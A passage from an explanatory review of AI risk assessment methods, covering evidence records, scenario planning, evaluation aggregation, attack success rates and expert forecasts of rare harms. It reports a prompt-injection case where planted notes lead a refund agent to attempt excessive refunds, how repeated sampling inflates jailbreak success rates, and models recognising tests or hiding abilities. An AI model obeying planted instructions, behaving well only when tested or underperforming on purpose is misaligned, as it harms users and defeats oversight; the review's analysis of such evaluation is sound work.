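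1 − 0.05^(1/n)

By this formula, 29 trials without a failure are enough for a limit of 10%, but a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995.

Srivastava's worked case is also about a refund agent. In 20 tests, the agent reads a document in which someone has planted a note to induce an excessive refund. It attempts the refund in three of them, which refutes the claim that such notes can't override the refund policy. The agent's reply to the customer can look normal throughout, so a test that scored only replies might not detect the problem. Testers also force 25 over-limit refunds, and none goes through. An ordinary report might record this as a pass. In R-BED the claim is unresolved, because the interval extends to 13.7% and the limit is 10%. (These intervals are two-sided, which is slightly stricter than the formula above.)

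The company then adds an independent check on its server, and a separate team forces 60 more attempts at over-limit refunds, and none succeeds. The planted notes still fool the agent, but the check stops the payments. The upper bound falls to 6.0%, so the claim is now supported. The rules still forbid a full release because the company has no evidence from realistic use that unauthorised refunds never go through. It may only run a pilot on 5% of customer requests for 30 days.

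Srivastava invented all of these counts, and nobody has validated R-BED in the field, so the worked case shows how the rules operate but not whether they prevent harm. The paper lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including that reviewers would agree on a claim's status more often than by chance and that teams could complete the record at an acceptable cost. Srivastava also warns that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

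R-BED handles updates sensibly by having assessors note which components each piece of evidence depends on. In the worked case, a major change to the language model invalidates the evidence on over-limit refunds, so the claim about those refunds becomes unresolved again, while a minor correction to the agent's instructions affects nothing. But many minor corrections could add up to a major change, and Srivastava leaves each organisation to set its own limit on them.

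### Planning for several futures

A scenario in STPA is one path to a loss, while in exploratory scenario planning it is a whole possible future. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) describes these futures as plausible narratives, each built on different assumptions about factors such as technology, social trends and regulation. Planners compare their options in each future without assigning probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that scenario analysis already appears in risk standards, and that the UK government has used it to describe AI futures ranging from gradual adoption to global catastrophe.

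Suppose the clothes shop has to plan its customer support for the next three years. The invented costs below are in thousands of dollars:

| | Agents improve quickly | Fraudsters learn to fool agents | A new law requires human decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a three-year contract for an agent and close the support desk | 300 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Sign a one-year contract and keep half the desk | 450 | 600 | 650 |
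| Use no agent and keep the whole desk | 700 | 650 | 600 |

The one-year contract is the cheapest option in only one future, but it always costs at most $150,000 more than the cheapest, while each of the other options could cost $400,000 more. A manager who wants to avoid an expensive mistake can choose the one-year contract without knowing how likely each future is. Probabilities could still change the choice, since the three-year contract has the lowest expected cost if the chance that agents improve quickly is above 70%. But the manager only has to judge whether the chance is that high, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

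In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend scenario planning for artificial general intelligence, which they define roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models directed by human researchers drafted most of the report, which was written for the research organisation RAND. Forecasts of when such AI will arrive vary widely. Prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s, while the median in a large survey of experts was 2047 for a similar milestone. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for futures that are plausible, important and neglected, as defence planners prepare for a war they consider unlikely. They also want planners to agree in advance on which developments would make them reconsider, such as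 AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks without human help.

Planners tend to prefer this approach when they can't agree on probabilities, can't postpone the decision, and can adjust their plans later. They may also find that a probability doesn't help them choose. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They still see a role for forecasting, and think that trends in computing power, for example, can inform near-term decisions.

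### Coverage, vividness and priorities

Analysts can't trace a path that none of them has imagined. Srivastava concedes this about R-BED, in which a claim can be "unresolved" only if someone has written it down. Past accidents are an incomplete guide. Ziosi and colleagues note that many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which may reflect public attention more than probability or severity. They also cite a warning that lists of risk types can give a false sense of completeness. STPA helps by making analysts go through every order in the diagram, but if the clothes shop's diagram leaves out the courier, its analysts could easily overlook the problem with printed labels.

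Quantitative models have the same gap, because a scenario that nobody listed adds nothing to the expected loss. The best remedy for both is probably to have a second team make its own list. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case recommend this, and they found paths to harm that did not require stealth.

Stories can also be persuasive for the wrong reasons. *From Prediction to Foresight* praises AI-written narratives as "vivid glimpses" of possible futures, but each added detail makes a story less likely, even if it makes it easier to picture. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has a 33% chance. A manager who reads a gripping account of a fraud ring may spend the budget on that and neglect the courier's labels. STPA offers some protection because analysts describe every scenario briefly and in the same dry style. However, Sarma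 and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake of planning only for comfortable futures that seem probable, which a detailed, unpleasant story may help correct.

The lack of ranking is a more serious problem. A company with 30 scenarios and enough money to address five has to choose among them, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* argues that scenarios without estimates can't support real trade-offs. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately left their findings unranked, because estimates from public information would have looked better founded than they were. They leave the ranking to developers, who have records of incidents and of how quickly reviewers work. This is reasonable for outside researchers, but developers still have to estimate likelihood and severity.

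As a partial solution, R-BED has assessors sort the paths to harm into four tiers for monitoring. They follow fixed rules about how bad the consequence is, how many people it could reach, how well the safeguards have performed in tests, whether the evidence is current and how soon anyone would notice. A path with a severe consequence and untested safeguards goes in the top tier. If money runs short, the top tier gets it first, apart from a share for random audits. Because the tiers only rank the paths, a manager can't tell from them whether another $10,000 would prevent more harm in the first tier or the second.

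The clothes shop can make some of its decisions without estimates. A warehouse scan costs very little, so it is worth blocking early refunds even if they are rare. If the only solution were to hire an inspector for $40,000 a year, the inspector would have to prevent 400 wrongful refunds of $100 each year to cover the cost, so the shop would need at least a rough idea of how many it pays.

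## How much information aggregation loses in practice

Theorems show that an average can hide differences that would change a decision, but they don't establish how often this happens with real AI systems. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured it in several settings. They suggest that a total score usually preserves the broad ranking of models but is a much worse guide to what a model will do with a particular question, for a particular group of patients, or when some mistakes are far more dangerous than others.

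### Stable averages and unstable answers

Real tests have produced a close counterpart to Reynolds's invented state B, in which half the questions improve and half get worse. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of made-up words in front of questions from four standard sets. This text contained nothing that could help or mislead. Each of eight models answered each question 20 times without the text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts.

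For each question, the researchers calculated the change Δ, which is the share of correct answers with the text minus the share without it. A model that answers correctly in 18 of 20 tries without the text and in 8 of 20 with it has a Δ of −0.5. The usual summary averages Δ over all N questions. Zhang and colleagues added the average size of the changes, the same measure that exposes state B:

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δₙ|) / N

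They also reported worst-tail degradation, the average loss among the tenth of questions that suffered most.

Both measures come out above zero even for a model that the text doesn't affect, because answers vary by chance. A model with even odds on a question might get 12 right in one set of 20 tries and 9 in the next, which looks like a drop of 15 percentage points. Selecting the worst tenth of questions also favors those whose scores fell by chance. To estimate this noise, the researchers simulated experiments in which the text had no effect, drawing both the "with" and the "without" results from answers given without it. They then subtracted the average of 1,000 simulations from the observed result. For Mistral Large 3 on graduate-level science questions, the observed loss in the worst tenth was 65.3 percentage points and the estimated noise was 12.1, which leaves 53.2.

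Average accuracy moved by at most 2.1 points in 27 of the 32 combinations of model and question set. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

| Model and questions | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Loss in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, general academic | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1, general academic | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3, short factual | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |
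| Mistral Large 3, graduate science | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, graduate science | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case of hidden change because its average did not move. The highest instability, 13.6, is a weaker example because the average also moved by 8.5 points, which anyone watching it would have noticed. The 53.2-point loss depends on only 19 of the 190 questions. As a check, the researchers chose the worst questions using half of the tries and measured the loss on the other half. The loss was 61.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 40.0 to 74.8, so it was large but its exact size is uncertain.

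Nobody could have predicted which questions were fragile from the questions alone. On the general academic set, the average correlation between one model's changes and another's was 0.00. Chance variation doesn't explain this, because the average correlation between two halves of the same model's results was 0.73. A company that wants to know which questions are fragile for its model has to test that model.

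Few real prompts start with pages of gibberish, but random web pages and earlier, unrelated questions also made GPT-5.4's answers unstable. A more important limit is that the models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to work through the general academic questions step by step, its loss in the worst tenth fell from 19.7 points to 6.4. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models tested without reasoning, and newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra may be steadier still. However, a higher average score doesn't guarantee steadier answers. In a separate test of smaller models, the further-trained version of Google's Gemma 4 12B was 20 points more accurate than the base version, but it lost 40.7 points in the worst tenth, compared with 24.5 for the base version.

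The average is enough for a company that cares only about its total number of errors, but an insurer that asks the same 20 questions about every claim should look at the worst tenth.

### Patient groups that nobody had labelled

Disaggregated evaluation helps only if someone knows which groups to separate, and the records may not identify the groups that matter. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. The model flagged 47% of patients with the condition, a measure called sensitivity. When the researchers divided the images by recorded facts such as age, race and the angle of the X-ray, sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60%. When they used an algorithm to sort the images into 15 groups by visual features and the model's predictions,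 it ranged from 10% to 98%.

The 98% sensitivity is weak evidence that the model works well in that group, because the model flagged nearly everyone there and correctly cleared only 2% of the patients whose hearts were normal. Since the algorithm sorted images partly by the model's predictions, it was likely to produce a group full of positive predictions, and sensitivity is high in any such group. A fairer comparison is how often the model scores a patient with the condition above one without it. This ranged from 67% to 89%, and only one of the 15 groups differed significantly from the rest. Much of the spread in sensitivity therefore reflects where the model's threshold for a positive result fell in each group.

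Patients are affected by that threshold all the same. In a group that contained unusually many men with a high body mass index, the model missed about nine in ten enlarged hearts. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that specialists assess such patients instead of relying on the model, which is a decision that a hospital could not reach from the overall figure. (A model that misses more than half of all cases would need a different threshold before any hospital used it, so the example is better evidence about the method than about medical AI on the market.)

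Searching for groups in which a model performs badly raises the same problem as the regulator's 20 separate checks, since some groups will look bad by chance. If a model has a 47% chance of detecting a condition in any patient who has it, and someone randomly splits 2,000 such patients into 100 groups of 20, there is about a 70% chance that the measured sensitivity will be 20% or less in at least one group.

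Bissoto and colleagues took three precautions against this. They formed the groups on one set of images and measured performance on another, so that poor performance due to chance in the first set would not carry over to the second. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each difference as the number of comparisons grows. Seven of the 15 groups still differed significantly in sensitivity from the remaining patients. Finally, they added two artificial marks to copies of the X-rays, which created four known groups, and the algorithm isolated all four. They deliberately gave the marks a strong effect on the model, so this was an easy test.

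Even a real difference can be hard to interpret, and the researchers could not fully explain several of the groups. When they replaced the general-purpose software that extracted visual features with software trained on biomedical images, they found gaps of similar size but between different groups. Four of the 15 new groups were associated with lung disease, compared with none of the original groups. The groups are probably most useful as leads for a radiologist to investigate.

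Even simple breakdowns would improve on much current practice. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the US, in which race or ethnicity was reported for fewer than 4% of devices and results by age group for fewer than 19%.

### Attack success rates that count different things

An attack success rate also depends on what the testers count as one success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare rates that estimate different quantities, or rates that don't accurately measure what they are supposed to.

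Their main example is a study of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to break its rules. The study reported success rates against Meta's Llama 2 of 89% for its own method and 31% for another. But it generated 392 responses per harmful request with its own method and used a scoring program to select the most promising one, while the other method got a single response. A 1% chance of success per attempt would become about 98% over 392 independent attempts (1 − 0.99³⁹²), just as GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% would become 51% over 50. A method that rarely works on a single attempt can therefore appear to work almost every time.

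Chouldechova and colleagues showed how much repetition alone can achieve. They sent Llama 2 a set of harmful requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that made its output very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best one scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges of success, so the gap between 83% and 88% is only approximate.

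An evaluator can calculate the success rate over many attempts from the average rate for one only if every request has the same chance of success. Suppose the average is 20%. If each request has a 20% chance, nearly all of them will succeed at least once in 50 attempts. But if a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate after 50 attempts is still 20%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Llama 2. At most settings the average rate for one attempt stayed near 20%, but the rate for 49 attempts rose as the output became more random, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Estimating the risk from persistent attackers therefore requires knowing how success rates vary across requests, which the average omits.

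Errors by the judge, usually another AI model, can also create a difference where there is none. If a is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average

reported rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

A judge can be right 80% of the time on each of two systems, both with a true success rate of 50%, and still produce different reported rates. If it recognises 76% of successes on the first system and counts 16% of failures as successes, the reported rate is 46%. If those figures are 90% and 30% on the second system, the reported rate is 60%. To correct for this, testers have to check the judge separately on each system.

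Some of the test requests are also harmless. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully, so a model that gave useful tips counted as unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the ten requests in the set's political activities category a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, but these problems come from how results are counted and would affect tests of newer models in the same way. Testers can avoid confusing one attempt with 392 by making the same number of attempts on every model and reporting that number. The judge's errors can still differ between models, which matters most when the rates are close.

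### Errors with unequal consequences

Air traffic control is a good setting for testing what happens when a metric treats all mistakes alike. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) explains why mistakes there differ in their consequences. If a system confuses two callsigns, it can assign one aircraft's clearance to another. If it gets a runway wrong, an aircraft may enter a runway without permission. In a follow-up study, *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026), Chang, Pham and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore asked eight language models to extract the instructions from 500 transcribed radio messages.

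The standard score, called F1, balances the items a model misses against the ones it gets wrong or invents, and gives every item equal weight. For their alternative, the researchers asked 40 air traffic controllers in three countries how serious it would be to lose each kind of information. The answers gave callsigns, runways and altitudes a weight of 1, and radio frequencies a weight of 0.4. The researchers then combined the items for each instruction with a weighted geometric mean. If u is the share of the total weight that the model missed, the score is approximately

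0.00001ᵘ

One model confused "ground" with "tower" in the name of the controller to contact. That item carried 8% of the weight, and the error reduced the score to about 0.4. Another error, hearing flight level 250 instead of 240, affected an item with 32% of the weight and reduced the score to about 0.02. A weighted average would have given 0.92 and 0.68, because the correct items would have made up for the wrong one.

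GPT-5.4 did best on both measures, with 0.74 on the standard score and 0.54 on the new one. The small Qwen3-8B did worst, with 0.31 and 0.11. Both of GPT-5.4's scores are far below what aviation requires, so the standard score was already enough to show that the models weren't ready. The gap between the scores also comes partly from the new formula, which penalizes any serious omission so heavily that every imperfect model scores lower on it.

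Comparison with human judgement is better evidence. Controllers rated how acceptable 200 of the outputs were. Their ratings correlated at 0.44 with the standard score, 0.59 with a weighted average and 0.68 with the new score. More than half of the improvement thus came from weighting the items by consequence, and the rest from not letting correct items offset serious errors. The ranking of the models changed less than their scores. GPT-5.4 stayed first and the two Qwen3 models stayed last, although Claude Haiku 4.5 moved from sixth to fourth.

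A second test found a much more important difference between models with similar scores. Pilots repeat instructions back to the controller, who listens for mistakes. Chang and colleagues wrote 1,000 such readbacks, 700 of them with errors, and asked models whether each was correct and how dangerous any error was:

| | GPT-4o mini | Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting instructions (new score) | 0.34 | 0.34 |
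| Judging whether a readback is correct | 79% | 78% |
| Giving the right level of danger | 49% | 53% |
| Rating the danger too low | 46% | 5% |

The models look interchangeable in the first three rows, but Qwen-Plus looks far safer for a system that warns controllers about dangerous readbacks, although its excessive caution might lead controllers to ignore its warnings. Chang and colleagues included equal numbers of each kind of readback, so the rates don't predict how often either model would err on live radio.

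### The evidence for a common factor

The best evidence against the critics comes from comparisons of whole benchmarks. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, adding up their scores loses little information. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. The median was 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories.

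Researchers use principal component analysis to measure how much information a total could preserve. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that this component captured 79.4% of the variation among 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning-effort setting) on 12 benchmarks from a July 2026 leaderboard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), using a related method on 156 models and ten benchmarks, attributes 75% to a single factor. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the share is almost 70%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a lower share, about half, for a more varied collection of benchmarks. Its small second component separated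 Anthropic's Claude models from most others because they were good at agent tasks and weaker at vision and mathematics.

Zhu also tested how well a model's average score predicts its score on a benchmark left out of that average. The test used the four of the 12 benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools, and predicted scores on each from the average of the other 11. The average accounted for 77% of the variation. Replacing it with three separate factors raised this to 81%, but with some statistical methods the extra factors made the predictions worse. A buyer who wants a rough ranking of general ability therefore gains little from studying all 12 scores separately. Epoch AI makes such rankings with a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that puts models on one scale even if they took different tests.

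Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from progress over time. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. In a three-factor analysis, Zhu found that the main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared, and 59.6% after adjusting for release date, though the uncertainty range for that drop included zero. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component's share of the variation on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 on, but only four of the newer models had scores on all four benchmarks. The result also depends on the method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that principal component analysis treats errors specific to one benchmark as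 if they were part of a shared ability.

Explaining 77% of the variance still leaves large differences between models. Variance is measured in squared units, so the typical size of the remaining differences depends on the square root of the unexplained 23%, which is 0.48. Two models with the same predicted score will therefore typically still differ by about half as much as two models picked at random. This matters most to someone choosing among models released in the same month for a single job. Specialised models are an extreme case. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites Epoch AI's warning that its index may give them low scores even when they are very capable in their field.

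These findings are compatible with the results on irrelevant text. A benchmark average covers hundreds of questions, so two models can have the same average but fail on different questions. The ranking of models can also stay the same while individual answers change.

All of these studies also measure ability, and a common factor in ability doesn't imply a common factor in harm. Gray Swan's results give some reason to doubt that a single safety score would work as well, since the models' ranking for cheating did not carry over to hidden instructions. Those results cover only a few models and two hazards, so they can't settle the question, but researchers could test it by repeating Zhu's analysis on a leaderboard of safety tests.

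### What richer numbers recover

Numerical reports can include much of what an average leaves out. Subgroup results show which groups the errors affect, if the groups are large enough. With 500 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Splitting the questions into 20 groups of 25 raises it to about 18 points in each group, so many apparent differences will be noise. Worst-case measures don't require the tester to choose groups in advance, but they need repeated trials. Zhang and colleagues needed 20,000 answers for each model and set of 500 questions.

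Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, propose reporting the whole distribution of a model's answers. The tester gives a model the same prompt many times, each time in a new session, groups answers with the same meaning and records the share of each. The tester then changes the prompt and repeats the process. The size of the shift can be expressed as the total variation distance,

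D = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₖ − qₖ|)

where p and q are the shares of each answer before and after the change. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common.

One of their test tasks is the classification of borrowers, and an invented case shows what the method can reveal. A bank asks a model to rate the same loan applicant 200 times, with and without a sentence that gives the applicant's age as 70:

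| Rating | Without age | With age |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 70% | 55% |
| Medium risk | 25% | 25% |
| High risk | 5% | 20% |

The distance is ½ × (0.15 + 0 + 0.15) = 0.15. The most common rating is "low risk" in both columns, so a bank that recorded only the most common rating would miss that the applicant's chance of a "high risk" rating has quadrupled. If the bank knows what each wrong rating costs, it can calculate an expected loss from the same table. The bank can't tell from the distance alone whether the change is unfair, since age may be relevant to some loans and the law may forbid its use in others.

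Garcia-Lorite and Merino acknowledge that the results apply only to the model, prompt and settings tested. Rare answers may never appear in the sample, and testers can't try every change that users will make to a prompt. Someone also has to decide which answers mean the same thing, and a careless grouping could hide the difference the bank is looking for.

### Facts that nobody collected

Even the most detailed of these reports lack some facts about how the systems are used. The chest X-ray study has no data on how many of the missed hearts a radiologist would have caught. Chang and colleagues didn't measure how often pilots make each kind of mistake, or how often controllers notice without help. An attack success rate, even when reported with the number of attempts, doesn't measure how many attempts real attackers make or what they do with the answers.

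Rismani and colleagues found similar gaps in their review of ethical measures. About 90% of the measures concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and the rest covered seven other principles, including dignity and personal freedom. Papers proposing the measures rarely documented how a score related to harm people experience, or what score should lead a developer to change a system. Most of the papers predate autumn 2023, so newer work may have filled some of these gaps.

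Some of the missing facts would be fairly easy to collect. A hospital could have radiologists read a few hundred X-rays without seeing the model's results, compare their findings with the model's, and estimate how many of its misses they would catch. Facts about attackers are much harder to get because successful attackers have every reason to stay hidden.

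## Whether the probability of rare, severe harm can be estimated

Hospitals see enlarged hearts every day, so they can count how many a model misses, but nobody can count AI-assisted epidemics this way. Supporters and critics of quantitative risk estimates disagree most about such rare, severe harms, for which estimates would matter most but have the least evidence behind them. Assessors usually have to rely on expert opinion and on tests in which nothing went wrong.

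### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a bank tries 300 times to make its AI assistant reveal another customer's balance, and never succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance that none of n attempts succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the bank can rule out any value of p that would have made its result less than 5% likely. The largest value it can't rule out satisfies

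(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which approximates the exact bound that R-BED uses. For the bank, it gives 3/300, or 1%. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, since the true rate could be zero. If people make 50,000 such attempts a year, the test is consistent with anywhere from zero to 500 leaks a year.

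Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two possible harm rates, a higher one p₁ and a lower one p₀, using the likelihood ratio

Λ = ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59% chance of passing all of them, and a model with a rate of 1 in 2,000 has a 77% chance. The ratio of the first chance to the second, Λ, is about 0.77. Multiplying the prior odds in favour of the higher rate by Λ gives the odds after the model passes every prompt. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would still give the higher one a probability of 44% afterwards.

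Clean results are much more informative about common harms. To halve the odds of a 1 in 100 rate against a 1 in 200 rate, 138 clean tests are enough. The number needed rises in proportion as the harm gets rarer:

| Higher rate (the lower is half of it) | Clean tests to halve the odds | Clean tests to cut the odds 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
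| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items. If 100,000 independent tests is the practical limit, a result with no failures can halve the odds only for rates above about 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur wants developers to stop asking for bigger benchmarks and to state what other evidence they rely on.

Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, and security companies gain when developers pay for more demanding tests. But the arithmetic is correct and easy to check. The result would still be weak if the two rates were less similar. When a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 is compared with a rate of zero, 520 clean tests give a ratio of 0.59.

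Kaur concludes that above a certain harm rate, a clean test is stronger evidence than a single failure. At a rate of 1 in 100, both results favour the safer hypothesis, because the more dangerous model would be expected to fail about five times in 520 tests. A clean result cuts the odds that the model is the more dangerous one by a factor of 13.7, and a single failure cuts them by a factor of 6.8. At 1 in 1,000, a single failure counts against the model and raises those odds by about half.

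### Tests that fail together

All these figures assume independent trials. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones.

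The assumption fails much more badly if the model recognises tests, because whether it has recognised the test can then decide every result. Let w be the chance that an unsafe model recognises the test and behaves well throughout. The unsafe model's chance of a clean result is then at least w, however many prompts the testers use. A perfectly safe model always passes, so a clean result can't reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by more than a factor of 1/w. If w is 30%, that limit is about 3.3. Kaur reaches the same conclusion in general terms from the data processing inequality. In UK AISI's replays, newer Claude models often stated that they were being tested, so developers can't assume that w is small.

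Improving the test can help more than lengthening it. In Kaur's invented example, a red-team campaign makes a dangerous model misbehave 90% of the time and an acceptable model 10% of the time. One unsuccessful campaign then reduces the odds of danger by a factor of nine, which would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. A campaign of 100 messages still counts as one trial, because the attacker adapts each message to the last reply. To measure the 90% figure, developers have to run the same campaign on a reference model that has the dangerous ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. The figure will be too high if the target model hides its ability and the reference model does not.

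Better campaigns can therefore provide strong evidence about what a model will do under attack. They don't show how likely someone is to attack it, or how likely an attack is to lead to a disaster, so assessors turn to experts for those probabilities.

### What panels of experts estimate

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which panel members see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. Assuming governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts' average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI systems with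 dangerous capabilities, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%).

The narrow interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, not the range of opinion within the panel. Members disagreed most about how much probability to give the worst outcomes. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. All of them considered themselves knowledgeable in the relevant field, and such people may be unusually worried. Saeri and colleagues call the figures a summary of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn readers not to combine them. If eighteen risks of 10% each were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but the risks are probably correlated and the panel did not estimate their joint probability.

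Another panel gave quite different estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and no more than a 25% chance of such an event by 2031. The median estimate for an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2030 was 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. The earlier panel thus thought a catastrophe from a single category of AI risk was about as likely as this panel thought a far less deadly event from any kind of AI was.

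Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since Saeri and colleagues also counted severe damage to democracy and privacy. Part of it may come from the choice of average, because they reported means and the Forecasting Research Institute reported medians. If nine experts say 1% and the tenth says 91%, the mean is 10% and the median is 1%. Both are valid, but a regulator with a 5% limit would act on the mean and not the median.

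Forecasts of biological risk are narrower in scope but still vary widely. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% under several assumptions about more capable AI. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only attacks by individuals. Its model estimates a 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic, rising to 1.0% with more capable AI. Eleven reviewers gave similar medians but with high uncertainty.

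The spread is clearest in a later survey of 77 people by Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

### Checking the experts

Nobody can yet check those outbreak forecasts, but the same 77 people also predicted the result of an experiment. It measured how many novices would complete a set of laboratory tasks, with and without help from the AI models of mid-2025:

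| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of the whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The panel expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the experiment found no significant difference. The superforecasters' predictions were the most accurate and the virologists' the least, although the groups were small and the differences could be due to chance. The result applies to 2025 models, and most of the panel expected later ones to help more.

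Experts overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory, but they underestimated how soon it would do well on a test. Most participants in the study by Williams and colleagues thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Because the two errors were in opposite directions, an assessor could not have corrected both by adjusting expert forecasts the same way.

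The 15 people who predicted the experiment best still disagreed about outbreaks. Their median outbreak forecast was 0.18%, and the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. When 65 of the original forecasters learned the results and saw each other's predictions, 26 lowered their outbreak forecast, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The range of forecasts also narrowed considerably. Some of this narrowing may reflect learning, but people who have seen each other's answers can converge without becoming more accurate.

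Other errors come from how experts' estimates are collected. In the ransomware survey for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, one expert was given a figure for a world without AI but seems to have ignored it, and gave an estimate three times lower for a world with AI. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The wording of a question can also change the answers. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of researchers in which the median dates for the automation of labour and for AI that can carry out most human professions were more than 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues add that no expert has a track record of predicting artificial general intelligence, so nobody knows whose forecasts to trust.

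### The Reactor Safety Study

American nuclear regulators faced much the same problem in the 1970s, when they had almost no severe reactor accidents to count. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that his team trace the many chains of component failures that could lead to an accident, calculate the probability of each chain and add up the probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). In its press release, the NRC put the chance that a reactor accident would kill a person living near a plant at one in five billion a year.

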